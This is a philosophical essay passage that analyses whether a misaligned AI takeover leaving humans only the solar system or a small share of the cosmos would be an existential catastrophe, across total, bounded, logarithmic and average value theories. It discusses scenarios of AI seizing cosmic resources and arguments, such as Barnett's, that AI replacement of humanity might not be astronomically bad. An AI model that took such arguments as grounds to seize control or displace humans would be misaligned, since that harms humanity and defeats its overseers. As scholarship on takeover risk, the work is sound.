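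Expected value also has drawbacks as a baseline, because it depends on whose evidence one uses and when. Someone who is already 95 per cent sure of the takeover in the example, and who otherwise expects the best future, starts with an expected value of 9.75 out of 100 (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5). For this person, the takeover destroys only about 49 per cent of the future's expected value, so it isn't an existential catastrophe even at α = 0.5. More generally, Greaves points out that when a bad outcome is almost certain beforehand, its arrival hardly changes the expected value. This may be acceptable in a definition meant to pick out events that change humanity's prospects, but it's odd that a takeover could stop being an existential catastrophe because everybody expected it.

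An extreme version arises after the takeover. Once people know it has happened, their expectations already take it into account, so supposing that it happened doesn't change them. Under the formula, people could then deny that it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves replies that the takeover was an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence available beforehand, and that people afterwards can say so in the past tense. The example above also uses expectations from before the takeover, but it doesn't specify how long before. Evidence from ten years earlier might give a much more hopeful baseline than evidence from the previous day.

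Greaves also considers a definition based on an event's actual effects, regardless of what anyone expected. On this definition, an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value, compared with what would have happened otherwise. If humanity had been about to destroy itself, an AI takeover that left people the solar system would therefore be a gain. But the definition could also count small acts as existential catastrophes. Helping someone across a road might change which people are later born, and through them bring about a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds it "arguably a little strange" to call the help an existential catastrophe, but not clearly wrong, since nobody could have foreseen the result or had reason to prevent the act.

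### When the share is one star system

If humanity keeps only the solar system and value is proportional to resources, the loss is an existential catastrophe under any of these choices. Humanity would retain about 10⁻²² of the value of the best attainable future. Raising α alone would change this conclusion only if the threshold had 22 nines after the decimal point.

Even with a much more pessimistic baseline, the outcome would still count as an existential catastrophe. At α = 0.9, it avoids the label only if the expected value of the future beforehand was no more than ten star systems, which would require near-certainty of disaster. Even someone who gave humanity a one-in-a-billion chance of the best future, and otherwise expected nothing of value, would have started with an expected value of ten trillion star systems. Losing all but one of those is still a loss of more than 99.999999 per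 cent. The uncertainty in the number of reachable stars, and the choice between counting stars, mass or light, could change *f* by a few powers of ten, which is far too little to change the classification.

If humanity kept a whole galaxy, it would have 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total. At α = 0.9, that still counts as an existential catastrophe unless the expected future was worth ten galaxies or less. Earth with its sunlight and the uploads are even smaller shares. Bensinger said that losing a galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe because a galaxy is such a small part of the whole. For the same reason, keeping only one galaxy is very close to losing everything.

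The only test case in which the choice of threshold and baseline could realistically matter is the one where humanity keeps 1 per cent of all resources. The loss is 99 per cent measured against the best attainable future, and 95 per cent measured against an expected future worth 20 per cent of the best. Both exceed 90 per cent. But if the expected future was worth only 5 per cent of the best, the loss is 80 per cent, which counts at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9. The choice of threshold and baseline therefore affects whether a case counts when humans keep a few per cent or more, and, for people who are very pessimistic about the expected future, when they keep some slightly smaller shares.

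For much smaller shares, whether the loss counts as existential depends on whether value grows in proportion to resources. If a single star system could hold 60 per cent of the value of the best possible future, keeping only the solar system would lose 40 per cent. That loss would be too small to meet either of Greaves's thresholds, but it would exceed Bensinger's threshold of 5 per cent. We can't determine whether one star system could hold that much value by choosing α.

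## What if value grows in proportion to resources?

On the total view, which adds up wellbeing no matter who has it, one star system falls far short of 60 per cent of the value of the best possible future. Suppose that one star system can support ten billion good lives. A second, similar system can support ten billion more, and the existence of the first ten billion doesn't make those lives any less good. Doubling the number of star systems therefore doubles the total wellbeing, and one system in 10²² contains one part in 10²² of it.

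Extra resources can keep adding as much value as earlier ones if they support new people rather than people who already have plenty. A second house does less for a family than its first, so people often expect extra resources to matter less and less. But a second family would get as much from that house as the first family got from its own.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used this reasoning to estimate what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it contains 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, the energy of one star might power a computer that performs 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, every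 century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could support a person. If an average star could sustain ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would still mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

The solar system could hold ten billion biological people on one estimate, or 10²⁵ simulated people on the other, which is more than a quadrillion times the present population. In either case, the whole accessible universe, with 10²² star systems, could hold 10²² times as many, so the solar system's share is the same. A protected domain could therefore contain vastly more happiness than exists today and still be a negligible part of what was possible.

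Bostrom concluded from his estimates that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically affect last for years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that Bostrom used the phrase for delay, but writers now typically use it for failed or flawed expansion. An AI that kept humans in the solar system for ever would cause waste in this newer sense, unless it did something valuable with the resources elsewhere.

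The argument doesn't require a utilitarian idea of a good life, and Bostrom says it also works if wellbeing includes noble character, close relationships or the appreciation of beauty. It does require that a person's wellbeing doesn't count for less when many others are happy or when it comes later. He thinks even these conditions can be loosened. If diversity is part of what makes a future good, for example, a growing population might add less and less of it, but the conclusion still holds as long as some other significant part of the good keeps growing with the population.

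### Counting the AI's share

So far this leaves out whatever the AI does with everything else. Let *h* be the value that each unit of resources produces in human hands and *a* the value that each unit produces in the AI's. If we count all cosmic resources as one unit, the value of the outcome is

V = *f* × *h* + (1 − *f*) × *a*.

On this scale, an empty universe has a value of 0 and full human control has a value of *h*. In the five test cases, the AI's use of resources is neither good nor bad, so *a* is zero. V is then *f* × *h*, which is 10⁻²² × *h* if humans keep only the solar system. On the total view, that outcome is about as bad as extinction in an otherwise empty universe.

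*Beyond Existential Risk* stipulates in its giant panda example that the AI's future has near-zero value. On the total view with *a* at zero, the near-zero value follows from the size of the domain. Even if an AI looked after humans far better than humans look after pandas, the total would barely change. Life in the solar system would have to become 10²² times as good to make up for the missing star systems, which the physical limits on computation probably rule out.

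But the total view counts wellbeing wherever it occurs, including in AIs and anything they create. The table shows V as a fraction of *h* for different values of *a*.

| Value of the AI's use per unit, *a* | Humans keep the solar system | Humans keep one galaxy | Humans keep 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to *h* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A tenth of *h* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| A thousandth of *h* | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
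| Zero | 10⁻²² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |
| Minus a thousandth of *h* | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.009 |

If the AI's use of resources is on average worth even a thousandth as much as human use, its part of the universe produces as much value as 10¹⁹ star systems used by humans. The one system that humans hold adds almost nothing to the total. An AI could reach this average by using a thousandth of its resources as well as humans would and wasting the rest. MacAskill and Assadi similarly argue that if human groups divide space between them, the future could have any value from almost nothing to the best possible, depending on how much territory goes to groups that use it well.

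A thousandth would still mean a loss of 99.9 per cent. The loss would be below 90 per cent only if *a* were more than about a tenth of *h*. If *a* equals *h*, there is no loss on the total view, even though humans have lost almost all the resources.

If *a* is even slightly negative, the outcome can be worse than an empty universe. If the AI's activities cause as much suffering as one star system of happy people could offset, that suffering cancels the whole value of the solar system. Humans with 1 per cent of all resources could outweigh much more suffering, as the last row of the table shows.

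The formula also implies that if the AI takes the universe, whether it spares the eight billion people alive hardly affects V. Leaving them the solar system instead of killing them changes V by *f* × (*h* − *a*), which is at most 10⁻²² of *h* when *a* lies between zero and *h*. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt that total wellbeing is all that matters.

### What would the AI's share be worth?

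One reason to expect *a* to be near zero is that the AI might have no experiences. A reader of Matthew Barnett's essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* traces this expectation to Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence as optimisation. In this picture, humans are powerful because they are good at finding ways to reach their goals. Joy, curiosity, friendship and consciousness are separate features of human minds that people value, but an AI could be extremely good at reaching goals without any of them. It might then fill the universe with machinery that nobody experiences or enjoys.

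Yudkowsky has also argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future could keep most of what humans care about and still be almost worthless because it lacked one part. For example, an AI with no concept of boredom might repeat a single pleasant moment forever. If wellbeing is only pleasure, the total view counts every repetition in full, and the AI's universe could be superb. The fragility argument is much stronger if wellbeing also requires variety, relationships or achievement.

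Some people would be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks these people are comparing AIs to children. He finds it just as realistic to compare AIs to companies, and to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. But he doesn't think every misaligned AI would be worthless. In a thought experiment he admits is implausible, people simulate Earth until a civilisation evolves in the simulation, then give that civilisation control of the real world. Its members might have no interest in doing what humans want, yet have lives as rich as ours.

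Barnett thinks that *a* could be high even for less exotic AIs. An AI that wanted only paperclips could still be conscious and feel satisfaction whenever it made one. Barnett doesn't see why this should matter less than the satisfaction somebody gets from a luxury watch. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it might also arise in sophisticated AIs. And because developers train AIs largely on human writing, a misaligned AI's goals might be closer to human goals than to making paperclips.

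The octopus is weaker evidence than it seems. As the same reader points out, someone who accepts the optimisation picture can agree that consciousness evolved several times and still ask why it should belong to the part of the mind that optimises. Octopuses and humans also both evolved as animals that had to keep a body alive. Barnett expects training in complex physical environments to put similar pressure on AIs, which is possible but hasn't been shown. His argument gives us reason not to be certain that *a* is zero, but much less reason to think that *a* is close to *h*.

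Even if the AIs were conscious, their lives might not be good. The reader expects them to spend far more time producing things than consuming them. Pain might be too crude a motivator for a mind that can foresee the effects of its actions, but fear and stress could still be useful to it. If the universe were filled with anxious workers, *a* could be negative.

An AI also needn't be conscious to produce value. Greaves notes that a takeover by an AI with no experiences, even one in which humans died out, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind. On the total view, what matters is whether such beings exist. But they would exist only if somebody or something wanted them to, or if they were a by-product of the AI's other goals.

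The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't show that an AI's arrangements will be too. MacAskill and Assadi reject a similar inference about how future civilisations will use resources. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors still makes working cars. We therefore need to ask which goals AIs are likely to have, not how many are possible. However, General Motors succeeds because it is trying to make cars, and a misaligned AI may not be trying to make anything good. Its training on human writing could give it some concern for wellbeing, but nobody knows how much.

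In a later essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) calls human extinction from AI a "catastrophe of replacement". An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the universe empty, whereas AIs that killed everyone could build a civilisation and settle the galaxies. He thinks being replaced by AIs would be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not an astronomical one.

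On the total view, that conclusion requires *a* to be almost exactly equal to *h*. If the AIs' use of resources were only 1 per cent less valuable, the loss would be worth 10²⁰ star systems. A 1 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe on most definitions, but it is still astronomical. Barnett could reply that we don't know whether *a* is higher or lower than *h*, so the expected difference might be about zero. That reply works only if the chance that AIs would do better than humans balances the chance that they would produce nothing of value. If *a* has a 30 per cent chance of equalling *h* and is otherwise zero, the expected loss is 70 per cent. Barnett therefore needs a reason to think humans would have left a lot of room for improvement.

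### Would humans have used the universe well?

Barnett argues that few people are total utilitarians and that most show little interest in adding happy beings to the universe. When humans create conscious creatures, he writes, they mostly do it for some other purpose, such as food. Many people would rather keep nature wild than turn it into something that supports more wellbeing. If humans kept control, he expects they would spend most of their resources on their own consumption.

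One reply to Barnett was that humans should keep control anyway, because they could hand the universe over to AIs later if AIs turned out to deserve it. A permanent AI takeover would remove that option. But the option is valuable only if humans would use it wisely, which is part of what Barnett doubts.

MacAskill and Assadi describe an argument that rich people would eventually turn to doing good. If someone gets less satisfaction from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but the same satisfaction from each unit they spend on moral goals, then with enough wealth they would spend almost everything extra on moral goals, even if they cared about them only slightly. People who controlled whole galaxies would certainly have enough wealth.

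MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this would secure a good future. People might never stop wanting more resources for some selfish goals, such as living as long as possible or collecting galaxies. If many people each wanted to be the richest, their competition could use up any amount of resources. People can also have mistaken moral goals, such as filling the universe with temples to their god.

How much these failures matter depends partly on how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones. "Extremity of the best" is the claim that the best uses are far better. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computation that generates the most pleasure per joule.

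They make the claim precise with a probability distribution over how efficiently future civilisations will turn resources into value. They exclude uses with zero or negative value, and any use at least 90 per cent as efficient as the one at the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the best is true if the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average among uses at least 90 per cent as efficient as the very best.

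Some people's descriptions of their own experiences support the claim. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said much the same about a few seconds of bliss during his epilepsy. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

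Research on perception suggests that value may grow more slowly than resources. The felt strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Pleasure may follow a similar rule. But some kinds of experience could still be much better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but both may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

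MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would choose a guaranteed ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life, or a gamble. The gamble gives you a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years with no net wellbeing and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as the best moments people have now, the gamble would offer more expected wellbeing. Most people would probably still choose the guarantee, but perhaps only because they can't imagine how good the best possible experience would be. Humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, and minds designed for happiness might reach peaks that humans can't. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim.

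Suppose humans in full control would have achieved only a thousandth of the best possible value. Then 99.9 per cent of the best attainable value would have been lost even without an AI takeover. But a takeover that left humans only the solar system would still destroy almost all of what they would have achieved. If they use the solar system as well as they would have used the universe, the fraction of possible value they achieve, *h*, is the same in both cases, and the outcome is worth 10⁻²² of full human control. Even if confinement somehow led them to use the solar system perfectly, the outcome would be worth only 10⁻¹⁹ of full human control.

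With a larger domain, humans could make up for the loss by using their resources better. If they kept 1 per cent of all resources and used it perfectly, they would produce ten times as much value as they would otherwise have produced with everything. If humans would have used everything that poorly, the AI could also match them by devoting only a thousandth of its resources to whatever is best.

Human control could even be worse than nothing, for instance if people spread something like factory farming to other stars. Greaves notes that some writers already think humanity's early extinction would be good because of what humans do to other animals. If *h* is negative, an AI that took almost everything and did nothing with it would greatly improve the future. Most people who worry about losing the universe assume that *h* is positive. They may be right, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

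### What if humanity wouldn't last long anyway?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether humanity has an astronomical future to lose. In *High risk, low reward*, he considers a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and ends in extinction with the same probability *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ. Adding up the value of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, gives

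*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent. In this model, greater danger means a shorter and less valuable expected future, although people who think humanity is in great danger often take this to show that a great deal is at stake.

If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century gives an expected future worth 20 present centuries. If value grows with the square of that number, the expected future is worth 180 present centuries. Value might grow with the cube for a civilisation spreading in all directions at a constant speed, which gives about 2,400. These totals are tiny beside 10²² star systems, because humanity would probably die out before settling many of them.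 Its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in five billion, and light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

If Thorstad's high-risk model is right, losing the rest of the universe may matter very little, since humanity was never likely to reach it. The AI in the solar-system case might even leave people better off, because it keeps them safe for as long as the solar system can support life. If that is a hundred million years, they would have a million centuries instead of the four they could otherwise expect.

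The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that this could make the expected future very valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. In his model, two centuries with a 20 per cent risk per century, followed by a permanent risk of 0.1 per cent per century, give an expected future worth about 640 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the figure is just over four.

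Thorstad doesn't think anyone has given a good enough reason to expect such a fall. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting politically. But India and China each contain over 15 per cent of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country's government. It might therefore take extinction more seriously, but hardly enough to cut the risk many thousandfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption becomes less useful to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most of the risk that worries people comes from new technology, such as AI and engineered diseases.

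These doubts are reasonable, but the takeover scenario makes permanent high risk harder to believe in. Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every risk. The AI in our scenario does this, holding the universe and protecting the solar system for as long as either lasts. If a misaligned AI can make a civilisation that secure, an aligned one presumably could too, so humans who had kept control would have had a real chance of a very long future.

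Uncertainty about the risk also favours the larger estimate. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of settling everything within reach has an expected value of ten trillion star systems. Thorstad's argument would therefore keep the solar-system case from counting as an existential catastrophe only if we could be nearly certain that humanity had no long future.

### Would aliens use what humans leave?

Another objection is that alien civilisations might use the universe's resources if humans do not. Bostrom limited his estimate to one supercluster partly for this reason. The larger the region, the less confident we can be that nobody else will have settled much of it before we could arrive.

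Aliens who will flourish whatever happens on Earth don't reduce the loss, which is why Greaves leaves their pleasures out of her measure. Aliens affect the size of the loss only if they would take over resources that humans would otherwise have used.

Suppose that if humanity died out and left nothing behind, other civilizations would take three quarters of the cosmic resources humanity would have used, and would use them as well as humans would. Only a quarter of the value would then be lost. This would make extinction from an asteroid or a pandemic much less bad on the total view.

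But the AI spreads across the accessible universe and takes the resources aliens would otherwise have found, as humans would have done. Aliens who arrive later may be unable to take them from the AI, even if they are much stronger. MacAskill and Assadi think a star system may be far easier to defend than to attack, because attackers have to cross enormous distances and defenders can surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers want. If *a* is zero, the takeover therefore loses nearly all the value of full human control, about four times as much as humanity's quiet extinction would in this example. On the total view, if aliens would have used the universe well, the solar-system outcome is worse than extinction, because the AI keeps the universe from them too.

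## What if a small share already holds most of the value?

Many people find it hard to believe that a flourishing solar system would be worth almost nothing. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a future they call Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. One star system could support this society, since the Sun gives off two billion times as much light as reaches Earth and the population is only about twelve times today's.

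MacAskill and Assadi ask whether anyone should give up a guarantee of Common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Their intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify this gamble. Someone who agrees, and who judges gambles by their expected value, must think the utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best possible future. That is vastly more than 10⁻²², but it still allows a loss of 99.8 per cent. To think the loss is below 90 per cent, they would also have to turn down a 10 per cent chance of the best future, or a 50 per cent chance to think it is below 50 per cent.

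*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) gives reasons to distrust the intuition. People tend to think one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and want something else. Judgements about ideal societies may go wrong in the same way. A society's small size is also an easy flaw to miss, because enlarging the society wouldn't benefit anyone already in it.

The intuition may also confuse how good a future is with how it compares to the best one. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren, although our own world with all its pain removed might be worth no more. Someone can therefore admire common-sense utopia and still accept the total view. But they can also trust the intuition and conclude that value doesn't grow in proportion to wellbeing.

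### Where the ceiling lies

MacAskill and Assadi call one view of this kind bounded total utilitarianism. It can be written as

V = F(W),

where W is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and F is a function that always rises with W but never passes a ceiling. More happy people always make the world better, but eventually by very little.

A ceiling also avoids some strange bets. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a player who values prizes in proportion to their size should pay any price to play. The total view leads to similar choices about the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed Common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is worth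 about 10¹⁷ star systems and the utopia only one. With a ceiling, a small enough chance of a wonderful outcome is never worth a large sacrifice.

How much value a small domain can hold depends on where F levels off. MacAskill and Assadi's example of a suitable function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises almost linearly from zero and then flattens out just below 1. Suppose wellbeing is proportional to the number of star systems, *n*, and V = tanh(*n*/*k*), where *k* sets the scale at which the curve bends. The table shows what fraction of the maximum attainable value each domain would hold.

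| Scale at which value levels off, *k* | Earth with its sunlight | The Sun's whole output | One galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 76% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One star system | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 76% | almost 100% |
| A billion star systems | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | almost 100% |
| A trillion star systems | 5 × 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹² | 24% |

People who keep only the Sun lose practically nothing if F levels off near the scale of one planet, but if it levels off near a billion star systems, they keep about a billionth of the value, which is nearly as bad as extinction. At a loss threshold (α) of 0.9, keeping only the solar system counts as an existential catastrophe unless *k* is below about ten star systems, or about two if the threshold is 0.5. A ceiling therefore helps only if it is low by cosmic standards. MacAskill and Assadi point out that it can't be too low either, because if the world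 were already close to it, even a splendid future would add little.

But F applies to wellbeing, which needn't be proportional to the number of star systems, so on a bounded view, what people do with their domain can matter more than its size. On Bostrom's estimates, a billion star systems would support 10¹⁹ biological people at a time, but a single star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds. If value levels off at 10¹⁹ happy lives, biological people confined to the solar system would fall far short, but a solar system full of happy uploads would exceed that number a millionfold.

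### A logarithmic scale

Value could also slow down without reaching a ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, so going from one star system to ten is worth as much as going from a billion to ten billion. Let

V = log₁₀(1 + R/r),

where R is the power that humans control and r is a reference amount. Adding 1 makes the value zero when humans have nothing. If r is humanity's present energy use, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, the whole accessible universe scores 35.3.

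| What humans keep | Score | Fraction of the maximum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads on a little hardware | 0.3 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Earth with its sunlight | 3.9 | 11% | 89% |
| The Sun's whole output | 13.3 | 38% | 62% |
| One galaxy | 24.7 | 70% | 30% |
| One per cent of everything | 33.3 | 94% | 6% |

Measured against the best attainable future, keeping only the solar system is an existential catastrophe at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9. The same is true of keeping Earth with its sunlight, though only narrowly at 0.9. The uploads case is a catastrophe at both thresholds, and keeping a galaxy is not a catastrophe at either. Unlike on the total view, the choice of α can now affect whether keeping a minute share counts as a catastrophe.

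The baseline can matter even more. In the earlier example, humanity had a one in five chance of the best future and otherwise faced a worthless one, which gives an expected score of about 7 on the logarithmic scale. The solar system scores 13.3, so a takeover that guaranteed it to humans would nearly double the expected value of the future.

These results depend heavily on r, and physics does not determine what r should be. If r is the Sun's output, a single star system scores 0.3 out of 22 and keeps 1.4 per cent of the value, which is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If r is 100 watts, roughly what one human body uses, the same star system keeps 53 per cent, which is not a catastrophe at either threshold. Relying on the figure of 38 per cent therefore requires a reason to measure from present energy use.

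Logarithms more naturally describe how much a person or group benefits from its own wealth. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how rivals might share greatly expanded resources, uses logarithmic utility to compare taking half of everything with taking 90 per cent. On the scale above, where having everything scores 35.3, the difference is only 0.26 points. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers giving humans 0.01 per cent of all resources and the rest to digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently. It suggests that, from an ordinary human perspective, this might be at least 90 per cent as desirable as humans having everything. The logarithmic scale gives 89 per cent.

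Even 0.01 per cent of cosmic resources is still 10¹⁸ star systems, and an ordinary human perspective here means mainly what humans would want for themselves. It is harder to justify applying a logarithm to the value of the whole future, because extra star systems would mostly support new people. Doing so means accepting that each new happy life matters less because there are already so many.

### If the average is what counts

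On the average view, one outcome is better than another if the people in it are better off on average, so the number of people has no value in itself. A solar system of happy people in an otherwise lifeless universe has the same average as a universe full of equally happy people, so the two are equally good. If life in the solar system were slightly better than life spread among the galaxies, confinement to the solar system would be the better outcome.

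*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) illustrates the contrast with ten billion people who each have a wellbeing of 1. We can either raise everyone's wellbeing to 2 or create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about seven billion of them. On the average view, raising the wellbeing of the existing people is better however many new people we could create, because adding them always leaves the average below 1.5.

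On the average view, a small share holds most of the value only if the rest of the cosmos is lifeless. The five test cases assume that the AI's use of its resources is neither good nor bad. That could be true if the AI creates no conscious beings, or if it creates trillions whose lives contain as much bad as good. These outcomes are equally good on the total view, but on the average view the trillions of extra lives would lower the average almost to zero.

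Beings that already exist have the same effect. Suppose there are N creatures whom humans can't affect, with an average wellbeing of *c*, and we add *n* people with an average of *w*. The overall average changes by

*n*(*w* − *c*)/(N + *n*).

If *n* is much larger than N, this is close to *w* − *c*, and adding more people hardly changes it. If N is much larger than *n*, the denominator barely changes, so the gain is proportional to *n*. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large enough background population, the average view ranks outcomes as a "critical-level" view does. A critical-level view works like the total view but counts only the wellbeing above a fixed level, here the background average.

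They also argue that the real background population is large. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, but animals far outnumber them. If there have always been at least 100 billion wild mammals and a tenth of them died each year, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived since the dinosaurs died out. A similar calculation for all vertebrates gives 5 × 10²⁰ over the last 500 million years. For comparison, about 10¹⁷ more people would live if humanity kept its present numbers for another billion years.

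Suppose 10²⁰ animals have lived, with an average wellbeing of zero, and future humans have a wellbeing of 2. If 10¹⁷ people live in the solar system, the overall average is only 0.002. If equally large populations live around all 10²² stars, the average is almost exactly 2. Staying in the solar system therefore loses 99.9 per cent of the value, even on the average view.

This result depends on how much animals count relative to humans. Tarsney and Thomas consider weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, which shrinks their mammal estimate to the equivalent of about 10¹³ humans. The 10¹⁷ people in the solar system would then far outnumber the background population, and confinement would lose only about one part in ten thousand of the value. Filling the solar system with uploads would have a similar effect even without discounting animals.

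Alien life could reverse the result again. The whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humans can reach, so if life is common, nearly all life is permanently beyond human influence. If there were 1,000 alien civilisations with an average wellbeing of zero, each as populous as the one humans might have built across the accessible universe, neither human future would affect the overall average much. But the larger would affect it 10²² times as much as the smaller, the same ratio as on the total view.

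### Should distant lives make a difference?

On the average view and bounded total utilitarianism, the importance of losing the galaxies could depend on how many fish lived in the Cretaceous, which seems odd. Both views are non-separable, meaning that when we compare two outcomes, we can't ignore people and animals whose lives would be the same in both. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that we might have to know about ancient societies or alien civilisations to decide what to do today.

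A defender could count only those we can still affect, which would leave out the past and most aliens. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. This restriction can also bring people with the same values into conflict.

In their example, Anna (they call her A) chooses between creating one person with a wellbeing of 0 and one with −1. The first would be dead by the time Ben chooses, but the second would still be alive. Ben then creates either three people with a wellbeing of 5 or one with 6. If Anna chose the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the single person at 6, which Anna counts as an average of 3. If she chose the person at −1, Ben creates the three people at 5, because that gives the higher average, 3.5. Anna therefore creates the worse life. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, but they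 can't reach that outcome if each follows the rule.

MacAskill and Assadi extend the argument about large populations to bounded total utilitarianism. If the universe already contains an enormous amount of wellbeing, humanity can move along only a short piece of the curve F. A short enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so value will again be roughly proportional to resources.

This works for some functions with a ceiling but not all of them. Near the ceiling of tanh, each extra unit of wellbeing closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If *k* is one star system, a single star system of happy people closes about 86 per cent of the gap, however much wellbeing aliens have already produced. All the other stars together can close only the last 14 per cent, so keeping just the Sun would not be an existential catastrophe at either threshold. But once aliens had filled ten star systems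 with happy people, the gap would be only a few billionths of the whole range, and human extinction would hardly matter either. Greaves's test would then have little point, because it uses extinction as its benchmark for an enormous loss.

A defender can keep aliens out of the calculation by capping the value of the difference humanity makes instead of the value of the whole universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain on this view to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, where only the contents of the bubble count. If the cap is low enough, one star system can hold most of the value, whatever exists elsewhere. But someone who holds this view might have to reject an option because humanity would contribute less, even if that option gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness and a better chance of reaching some.

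### Suffering without a floor

A limit on how good the world can be is much easier to accept than a limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this with a case called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can let this happen or create a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or make the population of sufferers ten times as large. They think it fairly plausible that creating the technology is right only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10 per cent. In that case, a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, and there is no limit to how bad the world can be.

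If there is no limit to how bad things can be, what the AI does elsewhere can easily outweigh the good in the human domain. A single star system of extreme suffering could cancel everything that humans achieve in the solar system. The same is true on the total view, although on that view humans with a galaxy or more could offset many such systems. With a low ceiling on value, a larger share would offer little protection. If the solar system already provides half of the greatest possible value, a larger share can at most double the good that humans do, while the suffering keeps adding up.

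The same asymmetry applies to futures that humans control. MacAskill and Assadi note that if Common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, a universe devoted to producing misery could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a tiny chance that humanity's descendants would create such a universe could then make human survival bad in expectation. An AI that took the galaxies and left them empty would remove that danger, so confining humanity to one star might be better than letting it settle them all. MacAskill and Assadi treat this apparent case for human extinction as a problem for bounded views.

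### Few views are easy to please

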